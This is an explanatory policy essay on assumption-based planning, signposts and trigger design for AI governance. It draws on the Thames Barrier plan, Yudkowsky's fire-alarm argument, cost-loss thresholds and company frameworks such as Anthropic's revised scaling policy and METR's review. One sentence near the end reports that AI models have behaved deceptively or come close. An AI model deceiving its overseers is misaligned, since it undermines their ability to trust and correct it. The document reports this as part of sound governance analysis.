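The tree applies to two kinds of action, shaping and hedging. In the case of model theft, a company that limits which employees can copy its model is shaping, because it makes theft less likely. A government that pays hospitals and power companies to fix their software faster is hedging, because it reduces the damage a stolen model can do without changing the likelihood of theft.

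Planners can take shaping actions only on outcomes they can influence. At the Army's workshop, participants easily found a shaping action for the world in which American long-range weapons no longer worked. The Army could spend more on research into defeating enemy countermeasures to precision guidance and stealth. They struggled with the world in which the Army had lost its leading role in keeping the peace, because the Army had so little control over that outcome. Similarly, an AI company can make its safety tests more reliable by paying outsiders to look for what its own staff missed, but it has little control over whether rival governments cooperate.

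Planners sometimes want an assumption to fail. A government might plan on the assumption that its rival will never accept limits on AI. It should hope that this is wrong, and it could try to change the rival's position by inviting the rival's scientists to test models jointly. Similarly, the Army's participants judged an imagined future in which the Army worked mainly at home to be better than the present, and they listed actions that would help bring it about.

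Hedging against theft takes more imagination than preventing it, because planners have to picture the aftermath in some detail. Dewar's team therefore strongly recommended writing a short description of a world in which the assumption has already failed, and asking people with varied backgrounds how the organisation should respond. In the Army's exercise, participants redesigned the whole service around a combat force of three to five divisions, a large reserve for work at home and a group of full-time soldiers to train it. They then asked which steps towards that design were worth taking at once. For AI, officials could imagine the morning after a leading model appears on a public website. They might wish they had a list of the companies most exposed to attack and someone with the authority to call them, both of which are easy to arrange beforehand.

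According to Dewar's team, business planners have found that more than six future worlds are unwieldy and fewer than three suggest a lack of creativity.

A hedge can also undermine the shaping it is meant to back up. Dewar's team compares this to meeting a wild animal, where the right shaping action is to stand still and look fierce. Backing away is the hedge. It would give you a head start if the animal attacked, but it may also provoke an attack.

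Preparing for an agreement to fail can weaken it. Suppose two governments agree to limit the training of dangerous models, and one of them stores extra chips in case the other cheats. The other government would treat chips that the declared data centres could not use as a sign of secret evasion. It might then start its own stockpile, and each government would have good evidence that the other no longer trusted the agreement.

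Dewar's team suggests either hedging in complete secrecy or waiting until signposts show that the shaping is failing. Secrecy is a poor choice because an inspector who finds hidden chips will assume the worst. Waiting is safe only if the warning would leave enough time to prepare, so the planner must return to the tree. Planners would do better to choose hedges that do not threaten the other side, such as training more inspectors or strengthening defences against cyberattacks. Negotiators could also write the hedge into the agreement, for example by allowing each side a declared reserve of chips under joint seal.

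### The Thames flood plan

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, used this reasoning in its *TE2100 Plan* (2012) for protecting London and the Thames Estuary from tidal flooding until the end of the century. Much of that protection depends on the Thames Barrier, a row of gates across the river at Woolwich that engineers close against high tides and storm surges.

The Thames Estuary planners expected the sea to rise but did not know by how much. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), a summary of the first review, they planned for a rise of 90 centimetres by 2100 but made the plan adaptable to as much as 2.7 metres. They also chose ten indicators to monitor. *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), on the second review, describes the method as "adaptive pathways". The plan contains several possible sequences of works and a framework for deciding when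 to switch between them as climate projections change.

The Environment Agency reads its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. Its *Taking an adaptive approach* lists indicators that include the number of people and buildings at risk, wildlife habitat and the condition of the flood defences. The agency also follows climate projections, government policy and scientific guidance. The 2021 review found that sea level rise in the estuary had accelerated over the previous few decades and that most defences were in good condition but deteriorating faster.

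Brand and Haigh report that the barrier can close no more than 50 times a year on average if it is to remain reliable, because each closure takes time away from maintenance. Their team built a tool that simulates many possible futures with different tides, surges and river flows to estimate how often the barrier will have to close. The results led the planners to change some of their deadlines.

The agency made several changes in 2023, listed in the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*:

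| Item | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Decide what will succeed the present barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning the upgrades downstream | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |

Raising the upstream defences is a shaping action, because it reduces London's reliance on the barrier and so helps to keep closures under the limit. The agency is also hedging by keeping every option for the barrier open until 2040, including two it did not favour in 2012. The date is set by the need to have a replacement for the present arrangement working by 2070. A decision in 2040 leaves 30 years for planning, approval and construction, rather than the 20 years left by a decision in 2050.

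That date may already be too late. In August 2026, Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior officials had told ministers the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because it was closing more often than expected. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* puts the cost at £20 billion or more. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build. If it does, a barrier needed in 2060 requires a decision by 2030, and one needed in 2050 required a decision by 2020. The agency already planned to reassess all the options by 2030, which would be just in time for a replacement in 2060.

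The reviews have worked in that the agency has carried them out and moved its deadlines when the evidence changed. Sea level changes slowly and is easy to measure, yet the date by which London needs a new barrier still moved forward by 10 to 20 years within about three years of the update. The planners also misjudged how long planning the downstream works would take, and had to double or triple the time allowed. AI planners should expect errors in both their forecasts and their response times, and check both equally carefully. They cannot copy the timetable, because a measure that doubled every four months would grow about 33,000-fold in the five years between two readings.

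### If no warning is ever clear

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that no clear, widely agreed warning will come before AGI. It starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke began to fill a room where students were answering a questionnaire. In five of the eight groups of three, no one reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone reported it 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

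In Yudkowsky's explanation, each student looked at the others, saw calm faces and did not want to seem panicky. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm bell, which usually turns out to be a drill or a mistake. People still leave when they hear the bell because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons why AGI will have no such bell:

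- **Even insiders are surprised.** Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and he oversaw the first one three years later.
- **Most experts are not at the front.** The most advanced project determines when the breakthrough comes, so what an average researcher finds difficult is weak evidence about the date.
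- **Tools improve.** Researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work is today. In 2017 Yudkowsky estimated that a student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks five years earlier.
- **Every achievement has two explanations.** When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, it showed that AI had advanced, but also that chess needed less general intelligence than people had thought.

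An expert is almost as likely to say "50 years" when the event is two years away as when it is 50 years away, so the statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Yudkowsky criticizes people who intend to start work on AI safety after some future event that they never specify. In an example he borrows from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, astronomers see an alien fleet that will arrive in 30 years. Nobody sensible would ignore it until it came closer, and anyone who proposed waiting should be able to produce a schedule showing what to do and how long before the landing to start. Planners can get such a schedule from the warning-time tree. Only the people who will act on its threshold have to agree on it, so they can choose it without waiting for the world to agree that danger is near.

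Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against actions that need wide consent. One company can change its own tests in response to a sign that others dispute, but a legislature needs a majority, and its members watch one another much as the students did. The obvious remedy is to pass a law that fixes the response before the sign appears. Yudkowsky would be pessimistic about that too, because he argues that institutions that have ignored a plain problem in many respects will not suddenly respond well to the next warning.

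Eliezer Yudkowsky's "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" offers a useful way to find signposts. At a conference, he asked a panel of leading researchers, most of whom thought AGI was far off, to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One thought that no system would reach 80 percent on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where the best result was then between 50 and 60 percent. Within months, a new system reached about 70 percent. A planner can put the same question to anyone who says there is plenty of time. If AI does what they named within two years, they have reason to reconsider.

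In *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021) argues that people usually deal with risks as evidence builds up, discussion grows, and a few people speak out before it is comfortable to do so, rather than by waiting for one decisive event. On this view, concern about AGI could spread gradually without any agreed alarm.

One reader replied that the record is against Grace, citing the COVID-19 pandemic, the Challenger explosion, the Chernobyl disaster and global warming. These cases show that gradual persuasion often fails, but not how often, because a disaster prevented in time attracts little notice. London's flood planning supports both sides. The agency has been moving its deadlines in response to evidence about floods that have not happened, but Britain built the barrier only after the North Sea flood of 1953 had killed about 300 people in England.

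By 2026 there was some evidence about AGI itself. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts by several methods have moved earlier. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Prediction markets now point to the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. RAND can publicly advise the US government to prepare for those short timelines. This fits Grace's account, because talk of AGI became respectable without any single event that everyone accepted as proof.

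Yudkowsky had expected that it might become acceptable to say AGI was ten years away, but only very shortly before AGI arrived. The change in opinion is therefore evidence against his prediction only if AGI turns out to be a long way off.

He has been largely right about the interpretation of signs. He imagined sceptics in the last years before AGI pointing out that no AI was writing computer science papers. Language models drafted most of Sarma and colleagues' report, with researchers directing the work and checking and revising the text. Yet the report finds that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Governments also disagree, as their split over the 2025 Paris statement showed.

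Planners should therefore answer "no" to the tree's first question for the arrival of AGI, and consider now any action that would be useless after it arrives. They can still expect usable warning for narrower assumptions. Sarma and colleagues propose two signs that should make planners reconsider long timelines: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Two officials who disagree by 20 years about when AGI will arrive could still agree on whether either sign had appeared.

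## Setting triggers for changing course

Officials who agree that a signpost has appeared can still disagree about what to do next, and the argument may use up their warning time. Planners can settle much of it beforehand by choosing a response to the signpost. The signpost then becomes a trigger, a stated condition paired with a stated response. The response may be as small as a meeting to reassess the plan.

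### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has six parts. The table below gives an illustrative example based on the earlier signpost about safety tests that miss dangerous abilities.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What people will look at | Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute on models already on sale |
| Threshold | Which result counts | One confirmed dangerous ability that the developer's own tests missed |
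| Decider | Who rules on whether the result counts | The institute's director, after hearing the developer |
| Response | What happens next | Every large developer repeats the missed test on its own models before its next release |
| Deadline | By when it happens | 30 days after the director's ruling |
| Waiver | Who can set the response aside, and how | The technology minister, by publishing reasons within a week |

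Who decides matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. A company loses money if it judges its own model too dangerous to sell. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a 2024 paper, recommends an international agreement that would give this decision to government AI safety institutes. The institutes have less reason to approve a model for sale, but they depend on the companies for access to it.

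A trigger's threshold usually has to be set well short of the danger, at the last point where a response could still take effect in time. Some triggers will go off by mistake, so the plan also needs to say who may waive the response. Otherwise, the most senior person present will probably do it without having to explain why.

Triggers differ in how firmly they commit planners to a response. Trip wires fix the response in advance. For example, US stock exchanges normally stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, as happened four times in March 2020. This works well because everyone can see the index, a short halt does little harm, and trading then resumes. Other triggers only require a reassessment. The Environment Agency takes readings for its Thames flood plan that can require it to review its deadlines, but it doesn't have to change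 them. Planners can also set a default between these two, so that the response begins on a certain date unless a named official cancels it.

### Where to put the threshold

For a response with a known cost, there is a simple rule:

act when the probability of harm > cost of acting ÷ loss that acting would avoid

Suppose a regulator can delay a model's release by three months, at a cost of £40 million in lost sales and postponed benefits. If the model has a dangerous ability that its developer missed, the delay would give the developer time to fix it and avoid £400 million of damage. The regulator should order the delay if the chance of such an ability is above 40 ÷ 400, or 10 percent.

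Delaying 100 models costs the regulator £4 billion. This avoids £6 billion of damage if each model has a 15 percent chance of hiding the ability, but only £2 billion if the chance is 5 percent.

The regulator can then work out which signs should trigger the delay. Suppose it starts with a 4 percent chance that the ability is there, which is odds of about 0.042. The 10 percent threshold is odds of 0.111, so a sign has to be at least 0.111 ÷ 0.042, or about 2.7, times as likely when the ability is there as when it is not. An outside tester's finding with a ratio of 6 would raise the chance to 20 percent and should trigger the delay. A critical newspaper article with a ratio of 2 would raise it only to 8 percent, which is below the threshold.

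Cheaper responses should have lower thresholds. Suppose the regulator could limit the model to vetted customers for £4 million, which would avoid half of the damage, or £200 million. The threshold for that step is 4 ÷ 200, or 2 percent. The chance is already 4 percent, so the regulator should take this step without waiting for a sign. After that, a full delay can avoid only the remaining £200 million, so its threshold rises from 10 to 20 percent.

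### When the rule misleads

The rule compares acting now with never acting, but planners can often wait. Suppose the tester's finding has raised the chance to 20 percent, and a test due in a month will settle the question. Delaying the release now costs £40 million. If the regulator allows the release and can withdraw the model later for the same £40 million, it has a 20 percent chance of needing to, so withdrawal costs an average of £8 million. Waiting is cheaper unless a model with the ability would have at least a 44 percent chance of doing its damage within the month. But if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, nobody can withdraw it, and waiting costs an average of £80 million.

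The rule works even less well for irreversible harm. An average over 100 cases is a poor guide to a catastrophe that can happen only once. The loss is also so large that almost any precaution satisfies the rule. If a disaster would cost £100 trillion and a precaution costs £10 billion, the threshold for acting is a 0.01 percent chance of disaster, and nobody can reliably distinguish that from a 0.001 percent chance. Sarma and colleagues warn that focusing on the cost of being unprepared can justify almost any level of precautionary spending. Those who favour precaution also tend to underestimate its harm, because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

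Sometimes the precaution also carries a risk of catastrophe. For example, a careful company that stops work may leave the lead to a careless one. Planners then have to compare the chance and size of the harm with and without the precaution, because a large possible loss from one option is no longer enough to rule it out.

Planners may also have no agreed probability to put into the rule, but they may not need one. The worried experts and the sceptics in Rosenberg and Karger's study, whose estimates were 20 and 0.12 percent, should both accept a precaution with a threshold of 0.05 percent. They would disagree about one with a threshold of 5 percent, and arithmetic would not settle the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues recommend looking first for actions that are useful in every plausible future, such as training people to evaluate AI systems.

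### If-then commitments

The main triggers in AI governance are if-then commitments, which are promises to apply specific safeguards or limits if an AI system shows a specific capability. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that people can adopt them without agreeing on whether major AI risks are close. Someone who doubts that a model will soon help a novice build a weapon gives up little by promising safeguards for a model that can.

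Karnofsky (2024) followed this in December with a sketch of capabilities that could serve as trip wires. In the general form he gave, if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment if necessary. This specifies what to measure and how to respond, but not who decides or who can waive the promise. It also postpones the disagreement, because the sceptic can easily make the promise while the capability seems far away. Keeping it becomes harder when the capability arrives, which gives the sceptic a reason to deny that it has arrived.

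By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of this kind, and 16 companies had said they would have one by the February 2025 Paris summit.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. A model with Critical capability could open entirely new routes, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development. The thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. The first version, from December 2023, also covered persuasion, but the 2025 revision dropped it. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

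In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It added monitoring and stricter refusals. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cyberattacks, also as a precaution.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" and has testers watch for a lower alert threshold, which should give some warning before a model reaches the critical level. In August 2025 the company reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

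Anthropic, too, turned on safeguards without being sure that a model had crossed the threshold. In May 2025 it activated its third level of protection, ASL-3, which includes filters that block dangerous chemical and biological content, and controls against the theft of its models. The companies had written their frameworks around whether a model has a dangerous ability, but in practice they acted once they could no longer rule it out. The cost-loss rule supports acting this early with filters, because the burden they impose is small compared with the harm they might prevent.

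### How Anthropic rewrote its thresholds

Anthropic has published the most detail about how such commitments fared. Its first policy, from September 2023, defined safety levels with stricter safeguards for more capable models. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, which describes a later version, restates the central promise not to train or deploy a model without measures that keep its risks below acceptable levels.

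In February 2026 the company replaced this promise. Anthropic (2026) credits the old policy with some success, since it pushed the company to develop better filters, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic also reports that thresholds proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. It then supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the study ended.

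Anthropic also concluded that it could not reach the highest safety levels alone. It cited a RAND finding that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is not currently possible, and it noted that government action on AI safety had been slow.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two columns. One lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and the other lists stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In an appendix, it promises to keep to the stricter column where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so.

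That argument may be correct, but acting on it removes the feature that made the original promise a trip wire. If a promise binds a company only when its rivals keep it too, someone has to check whether they do. The policy calls for independent bodies to do this.

### A threshold that everyone could argue about

The threshold for automated AI research has been the hardest to apply. Under the July policy, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also crosses the threshold if it sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving at twice the rate they would have without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

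Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that use it three times as efficiently, for a combined gain of 9 times. At twice that rate, the gain in a year is 9 × 9, or 81 times.

By the time progress doubles, AI must already be doing a great deal of research. Doubled progress means an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still grows threefold, methods have to improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3), which is three years' normal progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the required speed-up in methods at two to three times. She assumes that researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments matter equally, so labour has to speed up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. The assumption is crude, but she is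 right that labour has to speed up more than methods do. Anthropic accepts in the policy that it may be sensible to set earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and require less demanding responses.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, checked that section of the company's report with access to a private version. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but did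 not take part in the review, read its wider findings as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by the autumn.

A difference of 0.03 is surely smaller than the error in any such estimate. Outsiders could not settle the matter either. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

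On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market listing that the threshold had been crossed. It based the decision on what it expected from future models rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers expected progress as well as present models. Acting on expectations also makes sense because faster progress appears in test scores only after the research behind it is done. But Anthropic has not published which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

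Under the policy, the company plans at this point to pursue ambitious security research, record and analyse all critical AI development, assess its models' behaviour systematically, test its own filters more effectively than paid outside volunteers can, and report on progress, with outside review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the work on testing filters on 6 October, almost three months early. The plans do not include a pause. The trigger set no deadline, and in the November filing Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of having crossed the threshold.

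### The measures of 30 November 2026

Twenty days after the filing, Anthropic's chief executive announced several costly steps. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes them as first steps towards a law he would like Congress to pass. The company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones.

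| Measure | What ends it | Estimated effect on AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delayed by at least six weeks, to January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its security and alignment work | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| General release of new frontier models paused | Better filters against misuse | No estimate |
| 14-day wait before capabilities research | The calendar | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, if the wait continues throughout |

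The estimates are medians from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that the project modelled a pretraining delay during which other research continues, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but he was describing the effect on his company's position, while Lifland was describing when dangerous systems arrive. A delay can set one company back substantially and still hardly change that date. The main purpose of the six-week delay was to give Anthropic time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and six more weeks may help with both.

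Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company had decided to hold its next models to a higher standard than it could meet at the time. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he might extend the delay if the company was "not satisfied" with its progress by January. This leaves the company free to judge the evidence, but outsiders cannot check whether it is satisfied. The 14-day wait is much closer to a trip wire, since anyone with access to the records could check the dates. That may be why Lifland welcomes it as practice for the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes to require by law. Lifland estimates that this longer wait would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months.

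### Triggers in law

The European Union has partly made such frameworks compulsory. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to health, safety or society. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

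Under the code's safety chapter, a developer divides each risk into tiers defined by measurable features such as a model's capabilities. It describes the safeguards for each tier and estimates when one of its models will go beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far. If it cannot show that the remaining risk is acceptable, it has to hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it. The code also sets deadlines, which company frameworks often lack. After a serious incident, a developer has between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the harm. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine developers. However, each developer writes its own tiers, so a cautious company may set stricter limits for itself than a reckless one.

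California's SB 53, a 2025 law, addresses waivers by requiring large developers to publish a framework and fining those that do not follow it. Developers may change the framework, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

Amodei's proposed law would let the US government block both the release of a model and its use inside a company, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions. Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgment calls, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. That is a reason to choose carefully who makes those calls.

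### Trip wires or reassessment

Sarma and colleagues advise governments against treating indicators as trip wires. AI systems have passed professional exams, exhausted benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years, and gained users faster than almost any earlier product, but none of these milestones caused a dramatic change in policy. The researchers add that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their importance when they are reached, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They see indicators as useful for structuring ongoing assessment.

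The same report nevertheless calls for explicit, concrete triggers for reassessment. These include the two signs that should make planners reconsider long timelines, which are AI completing multi-week software projects and AI automating most AI research. The two positions are consistent because reassessing doesn't commit anyone to a particular answer.

Defenders of firmer commitments reply that people reassess anyway, and that under commercial or political pressure they will find reasons to carry on. Anthropic made a version of this argument in 2023, when it hoped its policy would force it to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The slowness of governments is another reason to pass a law before the warning sign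 appears.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks readers to imagine what people would have promised in 2020, such as pausing development if AI systems behaved deceptively. Since models have now behaved deceptively or come close, it concludes that companies should pause as if they had made the promise. Its warning about how quickly people get used to alarming things is fair, but anyone who writes a list of 2020 promises today already knows which conditions have been met and will tend to choose those.

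The milestones that Sarma and colleagues cite are weak evidence against trip wires, since no government had promised to do anything when an AI system passed a law examination. They show that a milestone has little effect on policy if no response is attached to it, which defenders of commitment could cite in their favor. Anthropic's record is a better test, with mixed results. The company carried out the response to its early threshold, which it could do alone and at reasonable cost. It rewrote the commitments for higher levels before they took effect because it did not think it could keep them.

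Planners should therefore reserve trip wires for responses that are minor or easy to reverse, such as filters, extra tests and short waits. For more burdensome responses, they can set a decision procedure in advance instead. A trigger might require a named body to meet within two weeks and publish a decision within four, with a temporary restriction in force until then. The restriction gives those who want to go ahead a reason to push for a quick decision. Such a procedure would improve Sarma and colleagues' triggers, which have a measure and a threshold but no named body or date for the reassessment.

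### Matching triggers to the policy

A sign that should prompt one kind of policy can be useless for another. Sarma and colleagues sort policies into three groups:

| Policy | What should prompt it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | A demonstrated capability, before release | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists |
| Jobs and economic adjustment | Observed effects on jobs, wages and productivity | Officials can measure these and adjust their response, if the disruption takes years |
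| Support for research and innovation | Nothing; it should continue throughout | Research programmes and training take years, and stopping and restarting them is costly |

For security, the team recommends assuming the shortest plausible timeline, because building test facilities too early would do much less harm than being surprised by a weapon. It also recognises that a capability may matter less than it seems if attackers still face practical obstacles. For jobs, waiting for evidence works only if governments have already prepared payments, retraining places and legal powers. These can take years to arrange, and a sudden wave of automation might overwhelm them anyway.

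In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a trigger of this kind for recessions. The US government would automatically send people money once the unemployment rate, averaged over three months, rose half a percentage point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. The first year's payments would total 0.7 percent of GDP. The proposal has a public measure, a numerical threshold and a fixed response. Policymakers wouldn't have to agree on what caused the job losses before the payments began. That would be very useful with AI, because economists may argue for years about how many job losses it has caused.

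The unemployment rate crossed Sahm's threshold in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed. Sahm herself thought the signal was exaggerated, because part of the rise came from new workers looking for jobs. If the law had been in force, the government would have paid out roughly $200 billion on a false alarm, although the money would have gone to households.

The same trigger could also miss real damage from AI. If an occupation that employs 2 percent of workers lost a quarter of its jobs and none of those workers found other work, national unemployment would rise by only about half a percentage point. A relief law aimed at AI would therefore need a second threshold for single occupations or regions. This threshold could be lower than Sahm's because payments would go to fewer people, so a false alarm would cost less.

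The rule for research support is the most questionable of the three, because public money for AI research can speed up development of the capabilities the security triggers are meant to detect. Sarma and colleagues concede that their categories overlap, and that a single demonstration may both raise security concerns and shift investment priorities. A government could keep funding most research continuously while making its support for the largest training projects depend on the security triggers.

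## Keeping watch and getting warnings acted on

A trigger has no effect until someone measures the indicator, notices that it has crossed the threshold and tells a person who can respond, and any of these steps can fail on its own.

### Organising the watch

Each signpost needs one owner, a named person who takes the readings and answers for them. If a whole team shares the job, everyone can assume that someone else has looked. The owner also needs a schedule, and planners can work out how often to look:

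longest safe gap between readings = warning time − reporting delay − decision time − response time

Suppose a plan will fail 16 months after the first usable sign. Testers take three months to publish a result, the minister takes two months to decide, and the response takes eight months to work. These delays add up to 13 months, so readings can be no more than three months apart, because the sign might appear the day after a reading. If the delays added up to 16 months or more, no schedule would be fast enough, and planners should consider acting before any warning.

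Owners should log the signs that an assumption is holding as well as the signs that it is failing. Grabo recommended chronologies that mix political and military events and include anomalies nobody can explain. An invented log for the assumption that only a few companies can train the strongest models might look like this:

| Date | What appeared | Points towards | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
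| 4 March | A start-up matches the leaders on a public test | Failing | The start-up's announcement |
| 6 March | Three newspapers report the result | Nothing new | The same announcement |
| 20 April | An audit shows that the start-up spent as much as the leaders | Holding | An outside auditor |
| 9 May | The start-up's researchers stop publishing | Unexplained | The owner's own check |

The last column guards against what Grabo called false confirmation, when reports that seem independent have the same origin. The entry for May might never matter, but if a cheap training method appears in the autumn, someone will want to know when the researchers went quiet.

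Grabo also wanted some analysts kept free of daily reporting. In a crisis, the people who write the daily summaries have to read everything that arrives, attend meetings and answer their superiors' questions, which leaves them no time to go back to the files, so they rely on memory. The Watch Committee's permanent staff worked only on indications. AI policy teams are under similar pressure, since they have to brief people on a new model or scandal almost every week. A small team could keep one person free to track indicators, and should avoid rotating the job, because the job's value lies in remembering last year's readings.

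In *The Warning Renaissance*, Proctor (2024) argues that an organisation does not need a dedicated warning office if it assigns four functions to somebody: searching for dangers nobody has listed, following the listed ones, supporting decisions during a crisis, and communicating warnings. A list of signposts covers only the second function. Someone therefore has to look for dangers that are not on the list, especially since assumption-based planning misses dangers that do not affect any of the plan's assumptions.

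### Where warnings break down

Most case studies of warning describe failures, and most concern the United States. Proctor (2025), in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, reviews a casebook of 16 short studies that tries to correct both biases. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to sorting warnings into successes and failures, and instead grades three parts of each case on a five-step scale from full success to complete failure: analysis (whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time), process (whether the warning reached the right people), and politics (whether those people took it seriously and considered a response).

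| Case | Analysis | Process | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| The European Union before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

US intelligence agencies knew in 2015 that Russian hackers had entered the Democratic National Committee's network. That September, an FBI agent called the committee's switchboard, which transferred him to a general help desk. An employee who later spoke to him doubted that he was really from the FBI and wrote an unalarming memo. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and WikiLeaks published 20,000 of its emails the next month. An AI institute that needs to warn a hospital about a stolen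 model could also struggle to reach the right person and be believed, unless the two have already exchanged contact details.

The European warnings got much further. The foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden delivered them in the EU's highest forum for foreign policy, but other officials considered the two men hawks on Russia and discounted what they said. People who have worried about AI for years can expect similar treatment. Planners can partly avoid this by choosing signposts that a known sceptic has agreed to in advance, and by asking the sceptic to confirm when a signpost has been reached.

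Ikani graded the cases from 23 public records, knowing how each had ended, and chose them to illustrate the scheme, so they cannot show which kind of failure is most common. The scheme is still useful for deciding what to fix. If analysts recognise 90 percent of threats, 80 percent of their warnings reach the right person, and that person takes 40 percent of those seriously, then 29 percent of threats get a considered response. Recognising every threat would raise this only to 32 percent, whereas persuading the decision-maker to take 60 percent of warnings seriously would raise it to 43 percent.

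### False alarms

Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe in the winter of 1939–40, often at the last minute. Some of the warnings the Dutch received came from inside German military intelligence and were correct when issued, but each postponement made them look false. According to Grabo, this is why the French and Dutch had not alerted their forces when the attack came on 10 May 1940.

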